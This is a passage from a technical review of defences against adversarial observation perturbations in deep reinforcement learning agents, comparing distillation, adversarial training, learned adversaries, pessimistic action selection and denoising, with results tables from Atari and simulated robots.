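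Another of their experiments shows that a student can do worse by copying a teacher's mistakes. They made a teacher worse by changing its preferred action in a quarter of states. Students that copied it in every state levelled off at about 2 to 4 points, while a student that copied it only where the teacher's expected return exceeded the student's own reached about 7. Similarly, a student that matched a vulnerable teacher on every possible input would be exactly as vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

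Surveys are a poor guide to whether distillation protects agents. Wu and colleagues set out to survey work from 2021 to 2025, but the three papers in their table of distillation defences date from 2015, 2019 and 2020, and only the 2020 paper tested an attack.

### Robust Student-DQN

Ilahi and colleagues place the clearest use of a student in a robust agent under "robust learning" instead of distillation. Fischer, Stalder and colleagues (2019), in *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, started from a practical difficulty. Earlier researchers had found that adversarial training applied directly to a Q-network badly damaged its play, sometimes so much that the agent failed to learn the game. Fischer and colleagues therefore divided the work between two networks with the same architecture, which learn together:

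1. The student plays the game, and the algorithm stores its experience.
2. The Q-network learns from that experience in the usual way, on unperturbed observations.
3. For each stored observation $s$, a one-step gradient attack finds a perturbed version $s_d$ that pushes the student away from its preferred action. The student then learns to choose, on $s_d$, the action that the Q-network prefers on $s$.

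If $S$ denotes the student's outputs, the loss in the third step is

$$-\log \mathrm{softmax}\big(S(s_d)\big)_{a^*}, \qquad a^* = \arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The arrangement works because Q-learning lets the Q-network learn from actions it did not choose, as long as those actions are varied enough. The defence can therefore disturb the student, the only network that plays after training, without corrupting the Q-network's estimates, which supply the student's training targets.

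The distillation targets contain only the Q-network's top action. Fischer and colleagues found that this suited their method better than the KL loss Rusu and colleagues had preferred. Fischer's group states that the distillation step is "not a defense by itself" and distinguishes its method from defensive distillation, which it describes as ineffective.

They tested the agents on five Atari games, using four steps of PGD with a budget of about one brightness level. The scores are averages over 15 games:

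| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Student, no attack | Student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222.0 | 3.3 | 112.7 | 121.3 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

The student kept most of its score under attack in every game, but the defense weakened its play in Bank Heist and Pong. Scores in Bank Heist and Road Runner varied greatly between episodes, so small differences there mean little. Fifty PGD steps did little more damage than four, but this is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems, because each of the $K$ steps moves a pixel by only $\varepsilon/K$. The attack can just reach the edge of the budget and has no steps left to search along it.

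Fischer and colleagues report no scores for a student trained on clean observations, so their experiment does not measure how much protection distillation gives on its own. They base their statement that it gives none on the classifier results. The experiment does show that a student can learn from adversarial training while the Q-network keeps learning to play.

A second version replaces the perturbed observations with output bounds of the kind used to certify single actions. Training gradually shifts from the ordinary loss to one based on the worst output within the bounds, while the allowed perturbation grows from zero to one brightness level. The students provably kept the same action for perturbations of 1.08 levels on average in Pong and up to 2.03 in Freeway, compared with 0.001 or less for an ordinary DQN. These averages do not certify every action in a game. The students scored 32.5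 in Freeway and 90.5 in Boxing, but only 5.1 in Pong and 5,167 in Road Runner.

### A loss without adversarial examples

Generating perturbations during training takes time, and an agent trained against one attack may fail against another. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a robust student without any. They began from Zhang and colleagues' bound on lost return, which is zero if no permitted perturbation changes the agent's action. The student should therefore keep choosing the teacher's preferred action $a^*$ under attack. If $\pi(s,a)$ is the student's probability for action $a$, its lead for the teacher's action is

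$$G(s) = \pi(s,a^*) - \max_{a \neq a^*} \pi(s,a)$$

and the action stays the same as long as $G(s+\delta)$ is positive for every permitted perturbation $\delta$. To avoid searching for the worst $\delta$, Qu and colleagues approximated the lead by a straight line:

$$G(s+\delta) \approx G(s) + \delta \cdot \nabla_s G(s)$$

With a budget of $\varepsilon$ per pixel, the second term can lower the lead by at most $\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_s G(s)\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes. If the lead is 0.6 and the absolute slopes add up to 50, a change of one brightness level per pixel lowers the lead by at most about 0.2. A student can therefore gain robustness from a larger lead or a smaller gradient.

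The loss has one term for each. The first is

$$L_{\text{gap}} = -\,\pi(s,a^*)^{\eta}\; H_{\text{rest}}(s)$$

where $H_{\text{rest}}$ is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities after rescaling them to sum to one, and $\eta$ is 1/3 in the main experiments. Minimising it raises the probability of the teacher's action and spreads the remainder evenly. Suppose the teacher's action has probability 0.7. If the other three actions have 0.28, 0.01 and 0.01, the lead is 0.42 and the loss is −0.26. If they have 0.1 each, the lead grows to 0.6 and the loss falls to −0.98. The method needs at least three actions, because with two there is only one left over, its entropy is always zero, and so is the loss.

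The full loss adds a penalty on the gradient:

$$L = L_{\text{gap}} + \beta\,\big\|\nabla_s L_{\text{gap}}\big\|$$

The loss doesn't use the differences in the teacher's expected returns among the actions it doesn't select. If the expected returns for three actions are 10, 9.9 and 2, the loss trains the student to treat the second and third as equally bad. An attack that changes the student's action may then be as likely to cause the disastrous mistake as the harmless one.

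Qu and colleagues trained each student on observations recorded from an ordinary, undefended teacher. Attacks reduced the teachers to −21 in Pong and almost zero in Freeway and Road Runner, so any robustness in the students did not come from them. The students' scores hardly changed under attack:

| Game | No attack | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | PGD, 50 steps, 3/255 | FGSM | Few-pixel attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
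| Bank Heist | 1,617 | 1,621 | 1,606 | 1,625 | 1,615 |
| Boxing | 74.2 | 81.9 | 77.6 | 78.4 | 74.5 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 34.0 | 32.8 | 33.8 | 33.9 |
| Pong | 20.7 | 21.0 | 17.1 | 20.3 | 18.7 |
| Road Runner | 29,252 | 32,076 | 30,622 | 31,324 | 30,084 |

Training was also fairly fast, averaging 18 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 41 seconds for adversarial training with ten PGD steps.

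Qu and colleagues compare these results with Robust Student-DQN, but misquote two of its scores. They give its attacked score in Bank Heist as 18.13, which implies that the agent kept only 7.6% of its unattacked score of 238.66. The original table gives 190.67, or 80%. The 18.13 is its attacked score in Pong, which they report as 19.67. The corrected Bank Heist score is still far below their own 1,621, but the two studies' DQNs already differed widely without an attack, scoring 222 and 1,308, so raw scores are a poor basis for comparing the defences.

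### Robustness or gradient masking

Qu and colleagues' student agents scored higher on average under the ten-step attack than without an attack in all five games. That alone is not suspicious, because if an attack never changes an agent's action, chance decides which average is higher. Zhang and colleagues' agent trained with output bounds also scored slightly more under attack in Road Runner. But output bounds later certified most of the actions of agents trained that way. The only evidence that the student agents are robust is that attacks failed, which gradient masking could also explain.

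The loss may make the gradients misleadingly small, which is how defensive distillation came to look effective. The loss measures how far the teacher's action leads the others in probability, after the softmax. This lead can be at most 1, where the softmax saturates. Suppose the teacher's action leads two others by $1{,}000x$ in the student's outputs before the softmax, where $x$ is a single input number. At $x = 0.05$ the lead in outputs is 50, the lead in probability is almost exactly 1, and its slope is about $6 \times 10^{-19}$. Both terms of the loss are close to their minimum. The straight-line approximation predicts that lowering $x$ by 0.1 makes no difference, but at $x = -0.05$ the lead in probability is −0.5 and the student picks another action.

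Qu and colleagues' proof does not rule out such a student, because it assumes that the error in the linear approximation cancels out or is negligible. In a saturated network, that error is the attack's entire effect. The example shows that the loss permits a fragile student, but not that training produced one.

These attacks do little to settle the question because they all follow the student's own gradients, and PGD starts each search from the unperturbed frame. Distilled classifiers had also withstood FGSM and the few-pixel attack before Carlini and Wagner broke the defense. However, PGD with the larger budget lowered the Pong score from 20.7 to 17.1, so the gradients in that game were at least somewhat useful to the attack.

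Qu and colleagues acknowledge that smaller gradients make perturbations harder to generate, but reply that a larger lead reduces gradient masking, citing earlier work on image classifiers. That would be a good answer if they measured the lead before the softmax and relative to how fast it changes with the input, because a lead in probability can approach 1 without moving the boundary between two actions.

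Their tests of $\beta$ do not show which explanation is right either. In Bank Heist, scores were stable for every value from 0.001 to 1, which suggests that the gradient penalty mattered little there. In Road Runner, only $\beta = 0.01$ kept the student robust to all the PGD attacks. They did not report results for a student trained without the penalty or for one trained with ordinary distillation, so the source of the apparent protection remains unclear.

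Several simple tests could help show whether the defense holds up. An attacker could use the student's outputs before the softmax, as Carlini and Wagner did with distilled classifiers. An attacker could also check for masking by testing whether perturbations computed on the student's undefended teacher, which plays the same game, do more damage than those computed on the student. Bounds on the student's outputs could instead prove that some actions are safe. Neither survey reports such a retest. Ilahi and colleagues repeat the finding that the method outperformed Zhang and colleagues' agents, and Wu and colleagues repeat the theoretical argument for the method.

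### What the teacher and the student contribute

The idea that distillation protects agents combines three claims with very uneven evidence. The boldest claim is that soft targets make a student robust. None of the four papers attacked a student trained on soft targets alone. Both defences use only the teacher's top action, and Rusu and colleagues needed sharper targets just to make the student play well. The only direct evidence comes from classifiers, where the claim failed.

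The evidence better supports using a student as a convenient place to attach a defence. Fischer and colleagues trained a student on perturbed observations without disturbing the Q-network, and they confirmed part of the gain independently of any attack by using output bounds. Qu and colleagues needed only 100,000 recorded observations per game, so an owner could in principle add a defence to an existing agent without retraining it from rewards. But a separate student is not essential, since Zhang and colleagues penalised changes in the Q-network's own outputs and still obtained agents that played well.

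A robust teacher might also make its student robust, as happens in adversarial distillation of classifiers. These four papers don't show whether this happens with agents, because none of them used a robust teacher. A direct test would distil an agent with certified actions twice, once on clean observations and once on perturbed ones, and compare how many of each student's actions can be certified using output bounds.

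Choosing the temperature could be difficult in such a test. At $\tau = 0.01$, a difference of 0.05 between two Q-values makes the better action about 148 times as probable as the other, so the teacher's targets would often be almost certain. Lee and Chung found that teachers with near-certain outputs produced less robust image classifiers. A higher temperature would avoid that certainty, but it would also make the targets less sensitive to the small differences in Q-value that a student needs to play well.

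## Adversarial training and detection for agents, and later retests

Several researchers took adversarial training from image classifiers and tried it on agents almost unchanged. The simplest version for a DQN perturbs some of the frames that the agent sees during training and stores them in the memory from which the network learns. Behzadan and Munir tried this in 2017 and raised an attacked agent's score in Pong from −21 to −5. In 2020 Zhang and colleagues retrained such agents with perturbations in half of the frames, then attacked them with ten-step PGD and a budget of one brightness level. They found no protection:

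| Game | Ordinary DQN, no attack | Ordinary DQN, attacked | Adversarially trained, no attack | Adversarially trained, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | −21.0 | 10.1 | −21.0 |
| Freeway | 34.0 | 0.0 | 25.4 | 0.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,308 | 56 | 1,126 | 9 |

Simulated robots trained with PPO did no better. Without an attack, an ordinary agent for Hopper, a one-legged robot, scored 3,168, while an agent trained with perturbations at half of its steps scored 174 and one trained with them at every step scored 6. When Zhang and colleagues tested a similar method in 2021, the Hopper agent learned to move and scored 2,755. But attacks reduced its score to 291, compared with 636 for an agent with no defence.

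### Why the classifier recipe fails

A classifier can learn from a perturbed training image because the image keeps its correct label, but an agent has only its rewards to learn from. If it loses every attacked game of Pong by 21 points, the rewards do not distinguish good actions from bad ones.

Some attacks make the task unsolvable even for the best possible policy. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. On open ground, the agent can lose most of its observation and still recover. If the attack hides everything while it is on the bridge, no amount of training will get it across. Weaker attacks avoid this problem, but the agent may learn very little from them.

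Even when an agent can still learn, training under attack may not teach it to withstand the attack. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* describes agents trained under attack in a small grid world with the ordinary Bellman equation. The updates used the agents' true positions, so false observations could not corrupt the learned values. In the worst of 22 test conditions, these agents scored −950 on average, barely better than the −969 of ordinary agents. The attacks changed which states the agents visited during training, but the agents were still learning the values of the unattacked game. Even an agent that knows those values perfectly chooses badly if a false observation makes it look up the wrong position.

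### Penalising changes in the action

Zhang and colleagues instead let the agent learn the game from clean observations and added a separate penalty for sensitivity to perturbations. The method follows from their bound on lost return, which is small when no permitted perturbation changes the action much. For a DQN, the penalty is

$$\sum_s \max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \max_{a \neq a^*} \big[Q(\hat{s},a) - Q(\hat{s},a^*)\big],\; -c\Big\}$$

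where $a^*$ is the action that the network prefers on the clean observation $s$, and $c$ is a small positive constant. If some permitted observation $\hat{s}$ puts another action ahead by 0.3, the penalty for that state is 0.3. Once $a^*$ leads by at least $c$ on every permitted observation, the penalty stays at $-c$ and no longer affects training. Here $a^*$ takes the place of the correct label. Unlike the stored frames, the penalty cannot deprive the agent of rewards, because the perturbed observations never decide what happens in the game.

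There are two ways to find the worst $\hat{s}$. PGD searches for it and may miss it. Output bounds, of the kind used for certificates, give an upper limit on the penalty, so lowering that limit also lowers the true penalty. The attacked scores below come from ten-step PGD:

| Game | Trained with PGD, no attack | Trained with PGD, attacked | Trained with bounds, no attack | Trained with bounds, attacked |
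|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | 33.9 | 23.7 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,245 | 1,006 | 1,235 | 1,232 |
| Road Runner | 34,032 | 20,402 | 44,638 | 44,732 |

Fifty PGD steps did no further damage to the agents trained with bounds. This training lowered their scores in clean play by about 6% in Bank Heist and 12% in Freeway.

For PPO agents with continuous actions, the penalty is

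$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_s \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)^\top \Sigma^{-1} \big(\mu(\hat{s}) - \mu(s)\big)$$

This is half of the quantity that the MAD attack maximises, so a good score under MAD mainly shows that training worked as intended. The robust Sarsa attack is a better test because it looks for harmful actions instead of large changes. In Hopper, one agent trained with this penalty scored 2,997 under MAD but only 1,403 under robust Sarsa, which was still about twice the lowest score of an undefended agent, 734. The gain was much larger on Humanoid, where the lowest score over five attacks rose from 884 to 6,074. The clean score also rose, from 5,271 to 6,624, so the penalty seems to have helped the agent learn this difficult task.

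A year later, Zhang and colleagues retested PPO agents of this kind with their learned adversary:

| Robot | Undefended, no attack | Undefended, learned adversary | Penalised, no attack | Penalised, lowest under earlier attacks | Penalised, learned adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,167 | 636 | 3,705 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| Walker2d | 4,472 | 1,086 | 4,487 | 3,668 | 2,908 |
| HalfCheetah | 7,117 | −660 | 3,632 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
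| Ant | 5,687 | −872 | 4,292 | 3,412 | 2,511 |

The learned adversary lowered the attacked score by about a quarter on Ant and a fifth on Walker2d, but all four defended agents still clearly outperformed undefended ones. On HalfCheetah, the defense reduced the clean score by nearly half.

### Training against a learned adversary

A smoothness penalty teaches an agent to act the same way under attack as it would otherwise, which is not always the best response. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) give the example of a valley with two bridges, one short and narrow, the other longer and wider. An agent should take the short bridge when it sees clearly and the wide one in fog. To learn this, it has to experience the consequences of acting on poor observations.

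Alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021, provides that experience. The algorithm repeats two steps:

1. Freeze the adversary, let the agent play on the perturbed observations, and update the agent to increase its return.
2. Freeze the agent, let the adversary perturb its observations, and update the adversary to lower that return.

Because the agent and the attacker improve together, the agent does not face a fully trained attacker while it is still learning to walk. The agent's networks must also learn from the perturbed observations. Zhang and colleagues found that giving the networks the true states during training made the results worse. They also gave some agents a recurrent network, which can remember earlier observations, because memory can help against an adversary.

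The table gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest average under six kinds of attack. For each method, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents and reported the one with median robustness:

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 7,117 / −660 | 5,687 / −872 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 5,417 / 2,170 | 4,894 / 33 |
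| ATLA with memory | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,766 / 2,485 | 5,612 / 716 |
| ATLA with memory and smoothness penalty | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 6,157 / 4,806 | 5,359 / 3,765 |

Memory alone gave no reliable protection. An ordinary recurrent agent fell to −886 on HalfCheetah and −513 on Ant. Training against the adversary alone did little for Ant, which has by far the most inputs for an attacker to change. Adding the smoothness penalty made the largest difference there. On Hopper, the penalty alone did not match ATLA at any strength, and the strongest setting reduced the clean score to 1,436. The penalty seems to address the network's sensitivity to its input, while training against the adversary seems to address weaknesses in the agent's choice of route.

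### Estimating the worst case without an adversary

ATLA roughly doubles the number of training steps in the environment, since the adversary has to be trained on its own games. Two other methods avoid this by using output bounds. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues (2021), penalises overlap between the bounds of different actions. Suppose perturbations within the budget can only move the preferred action's Q-value between 5 and 7, and another action's between 3 and 4. Then no perturbation can reverse their order. If the second range were 3 to 6, the ranges would overlap and a perturbation might reverse it.

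WocaR, by Liang and colleagues (2022), learns a second value function that estimates the return from each action if the attacks continue, as Nakanishi and colleagues explain. Training combines this worst-case value with the ordinary one, so the agent can learn to avoid a dangerous route without playing against an adversary. WocaR needed 2 million steps on HalfCheetah, compared with 10 million for ATLA.

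Nakanishi and colleagues wanted to reduce this cost further with soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that can reuse experience from earlier versions of the agent. ATLA does not fit this approach well, because an adversary trained on an old version of the agent may exploit weaknesses that the current version no longer has. Their method, VALT, derives the adversary from the agent's own critic. The agent's gain is the adversary's loss, so one value function can serve both with the sign reversed. The adversary shows observation $\hat{s}$ in state $s$ with probability

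$$\nu(\hat{s} \mid s) \propto p(\hat{s} \mid s)\, \exp\!\big(-V(s,\hat{s})/\alpha\big)$$

where $p$ is uniform over the permitted observations and $V(s,\hat{s})$ is the value of being in $s$ but acting on $\hat{s}$. With $\alpha = 1$, an observation that leaves a value of 8 is about 7.4 times as likely as one that leaves 10. A large $\alpha$ makes the adversary resemble random noise, and a small one brings it close to the worst case.

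One version, VALT-SOFT, trains a network to produce this distribution. The other, VALT-EPS, mixes random noise with a PGD-style search for the worst observation. On Ant, VALT-SOFT failed when every observation in the collected experience was perturbed. Nakanishi and colleagues found that an even mix of clean and perturbed observations generally worked well.

### Retesting the defences together

Nakanishi and colleagues attacked all of these agents except RADIAL in the same way, using random noise, gradient attacks, robust Sarsa and four learned adversaries. Each entry gives the score without an attack, followed by the lowest average under any attack:

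| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, undefended | 5,917 / −128 | 3,018 / 871 | 3,895 / 540 | 5,628 / −404 |
| PPO, smoothness penalty | 5,613 / 2,839 | 3,617 / 1,528 | 4,323 / 281 | 5,543 / 3,196 |
| ATLA | 5,082 / 3,504 | 3,484 / 1,806 | 3,948 / 2,359 | 5,433 / 2,408 |
| WocaR | 4,388 / 1,566 | 3,689 / 1,575 | 4,579 / 3,791 | 5,501 / −637 |
| SAC, undefended | 10,985 / −51 | 3,199 / 2,979 | 5,866 / 337 | 6,583 / −1,953 |
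| SAC, smoothness penalty | 6,350 / 2,026 | 3,237 / 2,947 | 5,840 / 5,180 | 6,790 / 68 |
| VALT-EPS | 6,027 / 4,647 | 3,297 / 3,212 | 5,901 / 3,442 | 6,332 / 1,487 |
| VALT-SOFT | 5,881 / 3,584 | 3,228 / 2,986 | 5,604 / 4,981 | 6,719 / 2,757 |

Two defences each failed outright on one robot. On Walker2d, the PPO agent with a smoothness penalty kept a score of about 4,000 against adversaries trained with PPO, but adversaries trained with SAC reduced it to 281, below the undefended agent's score. On Ant, WocaR scored at least 4,496 under every attack without a learned adversary, but one of the SAC adversaries reduced it to −637. Either agent could have passed an evaluation that used only one kind of learned adversary.

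Among the PPO defences, only ATLA (with a smoothness penalty on every robot but Walker2d) stayed well above the undefended agent on all four robots. It lost 14% of the clean score on HalfCheetah, 3% on Ant and nothing on the other two. VALT-SOFT was also robust on all four, although undefended SAC was already so robust on Hopper that there was almost no room for improvement. VALT used 1 million training steps for HalfCheetah and 3 million for Ant, compared with 10 and 20 million for ATLA. Its clean score fell most on HalfCheetah, to 46% below undefended SAC's.

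No method was best in every environment. The 2020 smoothness penalty had the highest worst-case score on Ant, and it also did best on Walker2d when Nakanishi and colleagues combined it with SAC. Small differences mean little, because each reported score comes from one median agent over twenty episodes, and some agents' scores varied by more than 2,000 between episodes.

The SAC agents were also vulnerable to a gradient attack that used the agent's own critic. It often did as much damage as a learned adversary, or more, and produced VALT-EPS's lowest score on both HalfCheetah and Ant. VALT's critic learns the value of each action under continued attack, which is the information an attacker needs. A white-box attacker who obtains the critic as well as the policy can therefore skip the compute-intensive step of training an adversary.

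Reinforcement learning does not seem to make networks reliably robust without a defence. Undefended SAC appeared robust on Hopper but collapsed on the other robots. In a 2026 study, image classifiers trained by reinforcement learning at first appeared more robust than ordinary ones, but under AutoAttack their accuracy was 16.71%, compared with 15.42% after ordinary training. The advantage almost vanished unless the training also included adversarial examples.

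### Adjusting the attack to the agent

A fixed budget treats every moment of an episode alike, although an attack that is harmless on open ground may be fatal on a bridge. Schott and colleagues therefore vary the size of the perturbation from state to state. Their reward-preserving attacks must satisfy

$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a) \ge Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a) + \alpha\big[Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a) - Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big]$$

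Here $Q_{\text{attack}}$ is the return that the best policy adapted to the attack could still achieve, and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ is the same quantity for the strongest attack within the full budget. If an action's return is 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest one, $\alpha = 0.6$ requires that a return of at least 68 remain possible.

The best adapted policy is not known in advance, so the method uses a slowly updated copy of the agent instead. A critic predicts the copy's return for 40 candidate perturbation sizes, and the largest size that meets the condition becomes the limit. The attacker then draws a size at random, usually below the limit but occasionally above it by design. The condition therefore holds only approximately.

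Schott and colleagues tested the method by fine-tuning a SAC agent on HalfCheetah. Agents trained against one fixed perturbation size were robust mainly at that size. Training with random sizes gave broader protection, but training against reward-preserving attacks with $\alpha = 0.6$ produced higher returns at every size tested and without an attack. These results support their explanation of why adversarial training fails, but they come from one robot and three training runs per setting. The main comparison also used the same gradient attack for training and testing, so it does not show how the agents would perform against a learned adversary.

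### Choosing actions for the worst case

The defences above change the agent's training and leave it to act normally afterwards. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, by Sun and Zheng, also changes how the agent chooses each action. The agent keeps a set $M$ of states that are consistent with everything it has observed and done so far. On observation $\tilde{s}$ it plays

$$\arg\max_a \min_{m \in M \cap B(\tilde{s})} Q(m,a)$$

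which is the action with the best worst-case value over the states it might really be in. CARRL, described earlier, also maximises a worst-case value but considers every state within the budget. Memory can rule many of those out. If an agent knows that it was in the left half of a room and has taken one step, it cannot now be at the right-hand wall.

Pessimism enters this method twice, in the Bellman equation during training and in the choice of actions afterwards. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning* separates the two effects in a five-by-five grid, where each step costs 1 point, gold is worth 10, a bomb costs 10, and the attacker can misreport the agent's position by one cell. The results are averages over 500 training runs:

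| Bellman equation | Choice of action | No attack | Adversaries trained against this kind of agent | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no attacks in training | Ordinary | 7 | −612 | −969 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Ordinary | 7 | −564 | −950 |
| Ordinary, attacks in training | Worst-case | −732 | −611 | −848 |
| Pessimistic | Ordinary | −15 | −690 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst-case | −687 | −435 | −744 |

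In the worst condition, most of the protection comes from choosing actions by their worst-case value, and the pessimistic Bellman equation contributes less. A designer who trained an agent pessimistically but deployed it with the ordinary action rule, which needs less computation, would lose most of this protection.

Without any attack, the fully pessimistic agent did worse than an ordinary agent did under attack from its own adversaries. About 70% of its unattacked episodes reached the limit of 1,000 steps, because three or four positions usually remained possible and one of them was often next to the bomb. The grid exaggerates this problem, since a budget of one cell is large on such a small map. In Atari, Sun and Zheng's agents lost much less performance without an attack, scoring 19.9 instead of 21 in Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 in Freeway.

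A continuous version of the grid, with a smaller budget relative to the map, gave a much better trade-off. Without an attack, the pessimistic agent averaged 3.7 and an ordinary one averaged 4.1. Against a trained adversary, the pessimistic agent averaged 1.3 and the ordinary one −18.1. Memory was essential, because a version without it that considered every state within the budget fell to −28.2. However, the pessimistic agent updated its set of possible states with an exact model of the environment's dynamics, which a designer would rarely have for a real robot or a video game.

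The grid experiments also show that the pessimistic agent did worse when its attackers knew more. It averaged −159 against adversaries that saw only its true position, and −435 against those that could also see which positions it considered possible.

### Detecting and removing perturbations

A defender can also clean the agent's observations without changing the agent. *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising* (Xiong, Eappen and colleagues, 2022) placed two recurrent VAEs in front of a trained agent. The first learns to reconstruct sequences of normal observations, and flags the current observation if any value differs too much from its reconstruction. The second then replaces the flagged observation with an estimate of the true one.

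The denoiser needs examples of attacked observations, which Xiong and colleagues produced by perturbing recordings of normal play. This avoided making robots fall during training. The denoiser acts only after an alarm, and the defended agents kept 91% to 100% of their clean scores. Against a learned adversary that did not take the defence into account, the defence raised a PPO agent's score on Ant from 558 to 4,574.

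Xiong and colleagues describe the protection as comparable with ATLA's because their lowest score was higher in five of ten comparisons. But four of those five were for agents trained with TD3, whereas ATLA's agents use a different algorithm, PPO. When both use PPO, ATLA's lowest score is higher on four of the five robots. On Ant, it is 3,765, compared with 1,042 for Xiong and colleagues' agents.

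They also tried adaptive attacks, which perturb the observation to mislead the agent even after denoising and to avoid detection. The largest drop in score was 28%, for the TD3 agent on Ant under an attack designed to change its action as much as possible. That agent's lowest score across all four attacks fell less, from 2,137 to about 1,770.

In more than half of the tests, though, the adaptive attack did less damage than the original one, and in one Hopper test the score rose by 63%. An attacker who knows the defence can always reuse the old attack, so these increases mean the new search was failing. Xiong and colleagues attribute this partly to the random codes in the VAEs. Randomness is a known cause of gradient masking, and an attacker could reduce its effect by averaging gradients over many random draws. The 28% is therefore a lower bound on the damage an adaptive attack can do, and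 probably a loose one.

*Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach* (Mohan, Rößle and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent defence that has had a weaker test. The defence passes each observation through three filters and averages the results. One filter adds random noise, one is an autoencoder, and one uses principal component analysis (PCA) to keep only the main patterns in normal observations. In a simulated motorway, FGSM lowered a DQN's average reward from 30.6 to 5.9 and raised its collision rate from 3% to 50%. No single filter brought the reward above 7.2, but averaging all three raised it to 18.4 and reduced collisions to 9%. In a simpler merging task, the reward recovered almost completely, from 2.9 to 11.5 out of 11.9.

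However, the attacker computed each perturbation on the network without the filters. PCA is a linear operation, the autoencoder is a small neural network, and the added noise averages out, so an attacker could compute gradients through the whole defence with little extra work. Until someone tries that, the results show only that the filters disrupt a one-step attack computed without them.

### Changes that no budget covers

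Diffusion models make much stronger denoisers. DMBP uses one to recover the true state from the recent history of perturbed observations, and DP-DQN combines one with a pessimistic policy. Sun and colleagues, who developed the SHIFT attack, tested DP-DQN in Freeway with attack budgets of up to 15 brightness levels, whereas most Atari defences allow for only one. DP-DQN still scored about 29 under PGD and PA-AD, close to what Sun and Zheng's pessimistic agent scored without an attack.

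Attackers can also work without a perturbation budget. Korkmaz proposed changes such as rotating or shifting the whole image, which do not depend on the agent's policy or require its gradients. Against DP-DQN in Freeway, a one-degree rotation lowered the score to 27.2 and a small shift to 26.8. The rotation changed 27% of the agent's actions, compared with about 3% for PGD, but few of those changes hurt its performance much.

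Both versions of SHIFT, which replaces the true frames with realistic false ones, did far more damage. CAR-DQN in the table is the agent that Li and colleagues trained on an approximate worst-case Bellman error:

| Agent | Pong, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-O | Freeway, SHIFT-I | AirSim, SHIFT-O | AirSim, SHIFT-I |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | −21.0 | 1.2 | 12.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 |
| Smoothness penalty | −21.0 | 19.4 | 19.4 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
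| WocaR | −21.0 | 20.2 | 20.2 | 5.2 | 5.1 |
| CAR-DQN | −20.8 | 10.2 | 15.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| DP-DQN | −20.6 | 21.8 | 10.6 | 18.8 | 4.8 |
| DMBP | −14.0 | 22.0 | 19.2 | 20.8 | 6.2 |

Without an attack, the undefended agent scored 21.0 in Pong, 34.1 in Freeway and 40.3 in the driving simulator AirSim. The three defences that train the network to be less sensitive gave no useful protection in Pong, although two of them had kept perfect scores there under one-level PGD. In AirSim, all three defended agents did worse than the undefended one. In Freeway, they kept a substantial part of their score, but an agent can score there by walking forward regardless of traffic, so some of those points may not depend on what it sees.

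In AirSim, the diffusion denoisers roughly doubled the undefended agent's score under SHIFT-O but gave no benefit under SHIFT-I. Both denoisers use recent observations to work out what the current frame should show. SHIFT-I falsifies those observations too, so they provide no basis for rejecting the next false frame.

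## Defence trials on encoders: contrastive training and distillation from a frozen teacher

The contrastive loss needs no labels, so the earliest trials of adversarial training on encoders added an attacker to it. Later trials froze an ordinary encoder and trained a robust student to match its embeddings. This is distillation with embeddings as the targets instead of class probabilities.

### Another view of the image in place of a label

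The encoder $f$ still learns from two altered copies, or views, of each image, but adversarial contrastive learning perturbs one of them, $x_a$, before comparing it with the other:

$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_a+\delta), z_b)/\tau)}{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_a+\delta), z_b)/\tau) + \sum_k \exp(\mathrm{sim}(f(x_a+\delta), z_k)/\tau)}\right]$$

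Here $z_b$ is the embedding of the other view and the $z_k$ are embeddings of other images. A linear classifier compares an embedding with one set of weights per class, and is trained to give the labelled class the highest score. In this loss, $z_b$ replaces the correct class's weights and the $z_k$ replace the other classes' weights, so each image is treated as a separate class.

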